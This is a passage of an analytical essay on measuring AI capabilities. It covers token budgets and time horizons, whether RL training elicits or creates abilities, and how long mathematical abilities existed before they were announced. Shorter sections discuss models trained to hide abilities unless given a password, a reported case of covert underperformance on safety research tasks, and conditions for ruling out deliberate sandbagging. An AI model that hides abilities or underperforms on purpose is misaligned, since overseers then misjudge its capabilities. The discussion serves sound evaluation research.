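If the longest tasks need the most tokens, a fixed token budget will remove successes at the long end of this curve and shorten the estimated horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested whether they do. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity exercises, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and compared that token count with the time a person needs for the task. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7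 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens. Suppose a ten-minute task needs 250,000 tokens and the need grows in direct proportion to human time. A 100-minute task would then need 2.5 million tokens, and a ten-hour task would need 15 million. With a budget of 2.5 million, the model would fail the ten-hour task even if it could do every step.

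When AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 2.5 million tokens, the model succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest exercises. Without the cap, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

Human time only approximately indicates how many tokens a model will need, though. AISI's rough guide is that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. Yet AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert at least eight hours. A strong enough model can evidently take shortcuts that the people timed for the estimates did not.

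In *More compute, more capability*, AISI calculated 80% horizons for cybersecurity at different token budgets. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The horizon became seven times as long with 20 times the budget, so each doubling lengthened it by a little under 60% on average.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is an extrapolation. In the earlier post, AISI said that its longest exercise took 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and many of the times were experts' estimates rather than measurements. It kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because models given more tokens succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

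*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*), and rerunning its failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised the horizon to 10.5 hours. This probably overstates the effect of the larger budget, because only the failed tasks were rerun, so the model could gain successes but not lose any.

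The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Forecasters often summarise progress by a doubling time, the number of months the best models' horizon takes to double. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cybersecurity in November 2025, and 4.7 months by February 2026. Both estimates used a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one.

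For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The high-budget horizon would roughly triple (2^1.6) in the time the low-budget horizon takes to double. Applying the same ratio to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, although the original estimate covers a longer period. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do, so a low cap understates newer models' ability by more.

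Other sources of error seem to affect the doubling time much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's software trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that affect all models alike shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

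A constant doubling time doesn't imply constant improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR is also running short of long tasks. It now has 31 that take at least eight hours, double the earlier number, but still considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026). The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

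Using more tokens on longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model less economical, since people also need more time for them. If a task takes a person ten times as long and the model uses ten times as many tokens, the model's cost relative to the person's stays the same. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more tokens on the same task to improve the chance of success. The rise in the horizon from 2 to 14 hours may involve both.

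### Where extra tokens stop helping

The gain from more compute depends heavily on the benchmark and on how large the usual budget already is. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators typically use with their own larger ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
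| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks using typed commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains behind the two largest averages varied widely between models. Both averages have a reported spread of more than 10 points in either direction, which suggests that some models gained very little and others gained more than 20 points. The FrontierMath average also comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half additional problems solved.

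The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the range of budgets that evaluators use, by which point the models had already made most of the improvement. AISI later reported that scores on the same benchmarks rose by about 25% when budgets grew from 1 to 10 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but almost nothing by stopping at 16 million.

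Every model's HealthBench score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program and seeing an error. A model answering a medical question has no comparable check. However, nearly all the HealthBench attempts ended before the limit of 10 million tokens, because McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The flat curve shows that these models had nothing new to add when asked to continue, but it leaves open whether a different scaffold could have made better use of the tokens.

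Models also stop early without a rule of this kind, and raising the limit does not help when they do. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

Some of METR's software results also show little benefit from larger budgets. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from more. In METR's later scaffold tests, quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed the result. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, likewise finds a plateau in every release period it examines. By contrast,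 AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds no plateau in long simulated exercises, where going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

The way AISI constructs its curves may exaggerate the effect of a larger budget. The score at 2.5 million tokens counts successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens of runs with a much larger budget. A model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have skipped some checks and finished sooner, so the true score at that budget could be higher. In its note, METR recommends telling both people and models their budget in advance, and says that nobody knows how large this effect is.

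Using more compute on each task can sometimes make up for a weaker model. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match the original's performance by using about 25 times as much compute on each task. But extra compute helps only up to a point, because the smaller model's scores level off sooner. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving with extra compute earlier than most of the newer models. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but their reductions in token use were uneven. Giving an older model as much compute as a newer one therefore closes some of the gap between them, but the older model may still fail the hardest tasks no matter how much compute it uses.

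## Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

Prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets leave a model's parameters unchanged, so anything the model does with them is something it could already do. Training changes the parameters, so if a model fails a task in every test and then succeeds after extra training, the training may have made a rare success common or taught the model something new. In either case, the ability was feasible for a team that could afford the training, but it's harder to say whether it was feasible with the original model. Forecasters need to know because an ability the model already has can appear at any time, while a missing one can't appear until somebody supplies the data and computing to train it.

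### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that training counts as elicitation when it makes the model more reliably produce behaviour it could already reach, and as creation when it extends what the model can reach.

The rule depends on what "reach" means. A language model gives almost every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can already write any proof, including proofs nobody has found. Li and Liu therefore use a narrower idea, "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. A proof that turns up once in 500 attempts is in this set for a tester who can run thousands of attempts, but one with a probability of one in a trillion is outside it for everyone.

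Li and Liu define the set relative to a model, a way of choosing tokens, a way of judging success and a compute budget, and deliberately give no single formula for measuring it. For repeated sampling alone, we can write a simple version. Let p₀(b | x) be the probability that the original model shows behaviour b in response to prompt x, let N be the number of attempts allowed, and let δ be the required chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The accessible support is then

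A(x) = { b : 1 − (1 − p₀(b | x))^N ≥ δ }

With N at 1,000 and δ at 50%, the set contains every behaviour with a probability of at least 0.07% per attempt. Raising N can change an ability's classification from created to elicited, so a claim that training created an ability means little without a stated N.

Li and Liu's mathematics also explains why elicitation can look like creation. Many reinforcement learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If R(x, y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives y the probability

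q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn nothing, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A tester who made one attempt before training and one after it would probably conclude that a new ability had appeared. If the original probability was one in a trillion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 45 million.

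Li and Liu distinguish four situations.

| Situation | The model before training | What produces reliable success |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already succeeds under ordinary sampling | Examples or rewards that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, over many attempts | Training that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or feedback on the intermediate steps |
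| Unsupported | Has no chance of success | New information or a different model |

The boundary between tail reweighting and barrier crossing is blurred. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it has a one in ten billion chance of producing a complete solution in one attempt. But if a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

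Defenders of reinforcement learning object that it can discover strategies no human has demonstrated, because checking an answer is often easier than writing a perfect example. Li and Liu agree that this happens, but they credit the search, tools or interaction that exposed the new strategy, since a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the system has produced. Their paper is an argument without experiments, so we can't use it to estimate how often reinforcement learning does more than make rare successes more common.

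### The original model catches up

Most of the experiments concern reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

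A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model answered 25 problems correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where lucky successes are rare.

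Distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested outperformed the original model however many attempts both had. In Li and Liu's terms, this looks like creating an ability, with the stronger model supplying the new information.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. But training a model for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, even under a lenient marking scheme that ignored formatting, so the longer training improved more than formatting.

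Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether the reported crossovers were larger than chance would produce. The standard for a crossover was evidence that the trained model leads with few attempts and trails with many. Yang retested nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model met the standard, and narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used, and three of those four failed.

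Token limits had distorted some comparisons. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of one original model's answers but only 12.2% of its trained version's. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems, with 32,000 tokens allowed per answer and 128 attempts per problem. The table gives each trained model's lead over its original in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Statistically supported crossover |
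|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Failing to confirm a crossover is weak evidence that none exists. Yang estimates that the earlier test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size it was designed to find. Small studies that do report a crossover are also weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive" after success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop of one problem in thirty.

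Totals also don't show how training affects individual problems. ProRL's original model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang found that the trained model's whole deficit at large numbers of attempts came from 2% to 3% of the problems the original could solve. On those problems, the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary reinforcement learning, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it originally could, but newly solved 5.4%. A trained model can therefore solve fewer problems in total and still solve some that the original did not.

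Yang's longest runs best support Yue and colleagues' conclusion in mathematics. Yang trained four versions of one small model with reinforcement learning and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on worked examples stayed ahead of the original throughout.

### Evidence of new abilities

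Other researchers argue that the training runs in such studies are too short or the tasks too familiar. ProRL was an attempt to train for much longer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but plateaued on others. ProRL's losses on Yang's competition problems are consistent with these mixed results.

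It's hard to prove that an ability is new when nobody knows everything a model saw in its first training run. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might let the model replace "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only if it ended on that letter. On the harder levels, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

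The original model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. It failed nearly 33,000 times in total, so its average success rate was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems on these levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every step. They found that the model had learned to combine several rules into one valid move. For example, it replaced "bae" with "a" directly instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a".

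A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a public language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned to remove one component at a time, and it solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough for this method. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits within 16 attempts, always using at least one combined step. It also used a kind of combined step that training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

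This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of old parts, but weaker evidence that it created the ability to simplify long circuits, because the circuits were hard only under the token limit. With a larger limit, the starting model might have solved many of them one component at a time.

Reinforcement learning could also be more likely to create an ability when the model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director, the original model solved 77 of 100 within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original didn't, and failed one that the original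 solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could do. Zhai and colleagues also explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the original model already had, which Li and Liu would probably call tail reweighting.

Larger gains come from adding outside help. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 0.1% and eight attempts per group, this happens more than 99% of the time. The ideal formula above assumes that some attempts succeed during training, but in practice all of them may fail.

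In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the student could solve. The student trained on these solutions before reinforcement learning, and the researchers ran three rounds of this process. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In total, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their originals had left unsolved, but failed on 38 that their originals had solved. The original models might also have solved some of the 226 if given another 256 attempts.

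*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a similar difference on 90 contest problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share that one model solved within 256 attempts from 57.8% to 60.0%, a gain of two problems. Training guided by a teacher raised it to 70.0%. In both studies the teacher contributed information, so neither shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities by itself.

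### Why the results differ

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for much of the disagreement in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They sorted mathematics problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained separate copies on easy problems, hard problems or the full set. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the original model solved 68.8% within 128 attempts. The copy trained on easy problems solved 66.4%, the one trained on the full set 67.9%, and the one trained on hard problems 69.9%.

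When Nguyen and colleagues trained on the hard problems for four times as long, the model's overall success within 128 attempts fell, but its success on problems the original model had never solved rose steadily. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting easier ones. The forgetting outweighs the gains on a benchmark where the original model already solves most problems, but there is little to forget on an unfamiliar task. The differences on OlympiadBench are only a point or two, so the contrast between problems the original model had and hadn't solved is better evidence than the overall scores.

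Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, controlled every stage of training and reached a compatible result. Reinforcement learning increased success within 128 attempts only when the first training run had left room for improvement and the new tasks were difficult but within reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes this dependence on the starting model as the current consensus.

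A forecaster can therefore expect reinforcement learning mostly to improve reliability on tasks a model sometimes does well, and to add abilities mainly where the model has the parts of a solution but rarely puts them together. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion. Leading companies train much larger models on a wider range of tasks, so the balance between improving reliability and adding abilities may be different for their models.

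### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

All these studies have to infer what the original model could do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) instead started from known abilities. It trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which methods could recover the ability without the password. It used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen tasks. Hidden abilities were harder to recover from the new kind.

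On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have enough access to the model.

The results don't show how often prompts miss an ability in ordinary models, because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose. A model may also hold back without being designed to, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

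### When training gives an upper bound

Testers who want to know the most a model could do may not need to distinguish between revealing an ability and creating one. If they are worried about what a criminal group could achieve by fine-tuning a model, both matter equally. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that testers can set an upper limit on what such a group could achieve if their own team is more capable than the group. The limit applies only to the methods and conditions of the time, so testers have to repeat the work as training methods and scaffolds improve.

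Using training to bound what a model might do in a different setting is harder. According to Redwood Research, a low score after training is trustworthy only under these conditions:

- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks. Ten varied tasks, split into five for training and five for testing, may be too few to ensure this.
- The training signal favours the model's best work. Human graders have to recognise better answers when they see them, and human examples have to be at least as good as what the model can do.
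- Training actually removes the underperformance, which requires enough examples and a method that can teach the skill in question.

Human examples can fail the condition about the training signal even when experts write them. On RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might therefore do worse than one working in its own way, and its score would understate what the model can do.

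Testers can check a training method by hiding an ability in a model, as in *The Elicitation Game*, and seeing whether the method recovers it. But they can only check whether the method restores performance up to a level that someone has already observed. If a model has an ability that no one has brought out, testers have no score to compare their result with.

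## How long did AI abilities exist before they were announced?

An AI model may have been able to solve an open mathematical problem long before a company announces that its model has done so. The announcement date is public, but the date when any model could first have solved the problem is usually unknown. Some of the best evidence on the length of this delay comes from mathematics, because its results are easy to date and computers can check many of the proofs.

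### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from a grid by shrinking it. Two grid points are √65 apart if one lies 1 step across and 8 steps up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. If the grid is shrunk so that these points are one unit apart, each point away from the edges has 16 neighbours at that distance, compared with 4 in the ordinary grid.

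With a good choice of unit for each n, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent is above 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more pairs, and most experts probably agreed.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that this amount can be at least 0.014. The model replaced the whole-number grid with richer number systems, in which many more differences between points have length one. OpenAI said it was a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. OpenAI had run it on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research.

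Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, simplified the proof and commented on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Much of the theory the proof needed was already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, explains that people still missed the disproof because a good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's construction to other number systems, and know enough of a difficult branch of number theory to finish. Each condition was unlikely, and all four had to hold for the same person. As with the laser, the ideas existed but were spread among people in different fields.

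### Hoel's demand for controls

The mathematician Xiao Ma then got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, to produce the same result. Erik Hoel, who says he read the whole transcript, discusses the rerun in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. The user told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them.

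Hoel argues that OpenAI's announcement implied that the new model was more capable than earlier ones, and that OpenAI could show this only by testing earlier models on the same problem as controls. Without controls, the model might instead have succeeded because it was tried on many open problems until it solved one, because something about this problem was unusually easy, or because elicitation was slightly better. Hoel accepts that some earlier version of the model could never have found the disproof, but says nobody knows which one. He compares the new model to Dumbo, the film elephant who can already fly but believes he needs a magic feather, because training might have done little more than remove the need for a hint.

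Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier. Brown and Hoel can both be right, because Hoel is asking whether the disproof was feasible with the older model, and Brown is talking about how much help and computing it takes.

The rerun can't settle the question because GPT-5.5 Pro was told that a disproof existed, which gave away part of the answer. A column by the Mathematical Association of America names two things the model brought to the problem: it assumed Erdős was wrong, and it was willing to keep working until it found a counterexample. The hint supplied the assumption and a good reason to make the effort.

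Timothy Gowers, one of the companion paper's contributors, suggests a way to measure how much a hint is worth. He and his Cambridge colleagues think of a proof's difficulty in terms of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possible hints, so a rough measure of difficulty is 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. "Look for a counterexample" would be worth one bit if a proof and a counterexample were equally likely. Gowers thinks it was worth more here because experts expected a proof. Learning that something with probability p is true provides log₂(1/p) bits, so if experts put the chance of a counterexample at 5%, the hint was worth about 4.3 bits.

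The same reasoning suggests how much computing the hint saved. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.5 Pro without a hint would try to disprove the conjecture in only 5% of its attempts, and that 10% of those would succeed. A tester would then need 200 attempts on average without the hint, compared with ten with it. GPT-5.5 Pro would have the ability either way, but showing it without the hint would take twenty times as much computing.

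A tester can also give this hint without knowing the answer. Hoel suggests telling the model that the problem is already solved, asking it for a set of ideas, and having it pursue each one to the end. Pursuing every idea would also replace the user's choice of which one to develop. That choice may have given the model more information if the user had seen OpenAI's proof. If the conjecture is true, telling the model that a disproof exists would waste money and might produce false disproofs, so the tester would need a reliable checker.

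GPT-5.5 Pro could therefore probably have produced the disproof before OpenAI announced it, though at an unknown price. A more convincing rerun would also have to block web access, since the proof was public by then. The model could do some research without elaborate elicitation. The Decoder reports that Gowers used plain prompts to give it open problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. In 17 minutes, it improved one of Nathanson's bounds from exponential to quadratic, which is the best possible.

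### Five weaknesses in the evidence

The unit distance result has the same weaknesses as most announcements of this kind. The mathematician Terence Tao described four of these weaknesses in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom added the comparison between models.

| Weakness | What outsiders don't know | In the unit distance case |
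|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How many problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI tried a "collection" of problems and announced one success |
| Cost | The number of attempts and the computing used | OpenAI later measured success on this problem at different amounts of computing, but gave no cost for the whole search |
| Human guidance | How far skilled users steered the model | OpenAI reported no guidance, but outside experts saw only an edited record of the model's reasoning |
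| Contamination | How much of the solution was already in the literature | Many of the ingredients were, but the combination was new |
| Comparison between models | When a model first became able to do it | The known comparison is the rerun with hints |

The detail about the edited record comes from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The blogger rybindmitry estimated that the successful attempt alone cost between $100 and $540, depending on the price per token, assuming that the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120-page summary OpenAI reported, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens. If OpenAI had made one such attempt at each of 500 problems, the search would have cost between $50,000 and $270,000.

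Reporting bias also affects estimates of how long abilities existed before they were announced. Suppose a company tries its new model on 500 problems, the model solves one, and the company never gives the other 499 to older models. The older models might be able to solve one of those, which would show that they had a similar ability, but nobody would find out.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to avoid most of these weaknesses. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Any solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. All 68 were open in August 2026, so no model could have memorised a complete solution.

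A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The prompt doesn't include the answer, because nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It has no internet connection, but it can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checks the finished proof and rejects attempts to cheat, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

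Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. At $300 per attempt, a resolution by GPT-6 Astra costs about $10,000 on average.

A difference of two problems in 68 could easily be luck, but further attempts make the result more convincing. Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each success cost less than $300. The other four models had each tried both conjectures once with the same budget, and all eight attempts had failed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail only once in 256 cases. A 10% chance is harder to rule out, because all eight would then fail 43% of the time. An older model may have been able to resolve these conjectures occasionally,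 but Astra could do so reliably.

Astra resolved three more conjectures in extra attempts, some with larger budgets. The oldest, a 1931 conjecture by Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n members could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, and the successful ones cost $405 and $1,384. It resolved each of the other two conjectures in one of three attempts, so a tester who tried either of them once would probably have missed the ability.

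Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Some arguments rely on standard results that Lean's library lacks, so the model has to prove those as well.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month.

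### New ability or problems nobody had tried

The October release contained results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions are about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

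On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with unreleased Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

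Such a sudden wave could mean that models became much better at mathematics, or that they had been good enough for some time and people had only just begun to try them on open problems.

Many of AI's early successes with Erdős problems were possible because mathematicians had neglected the problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems went from open to solved on Bloom's website between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. At least one solution required no special elicitation. In spring 2026, an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, solved a problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the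 future of mathematics* (2026).

One rerun also showed the same ability in several models. After GPT-5.4 Pro became the first to solve one of Epoch's open problems, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and another version of GPT-5.4 also solved it when given a general scaffold (*Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*). The first announcement had made the ability look specific to one model, but three others were about as capable.

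Mathematicians were also using AI far more by the summer. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Tara Abrishami finds that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. More attempts would produce more solutions even if the models had stayed the same.

Neglect is a poor explanation for the results since August, though. The problems at the top of djbinder's ranking are the ones mathematicians discuss most, and many people had worked on them for decades. They may have neglected particular approaches, as they did with the unit distance conjecture, which they mostly tried to prove rather than disprove. If that were the main reason, we would expect most AI results to be counterexamples to widely believed conjectures. But among the top 300 problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over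 the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 21%, for OpenAI's October release.

FrontierMath Erdős provides stronger evidence, because a model had already tried its problems. By late October, 17 of them had been resolved, five by Astra. Astra had attempted each of the other 12 at least once, and Epoch gave it two to five complete attempts at most of the conjectures it failed. Its failed attempts in the main test cost $545 to $572 each, well above the intended limit, because Epoch had not known the model's price. The 12 problems were then resolved within about two months, so a lack of AI attempts can't explain why they were still open.

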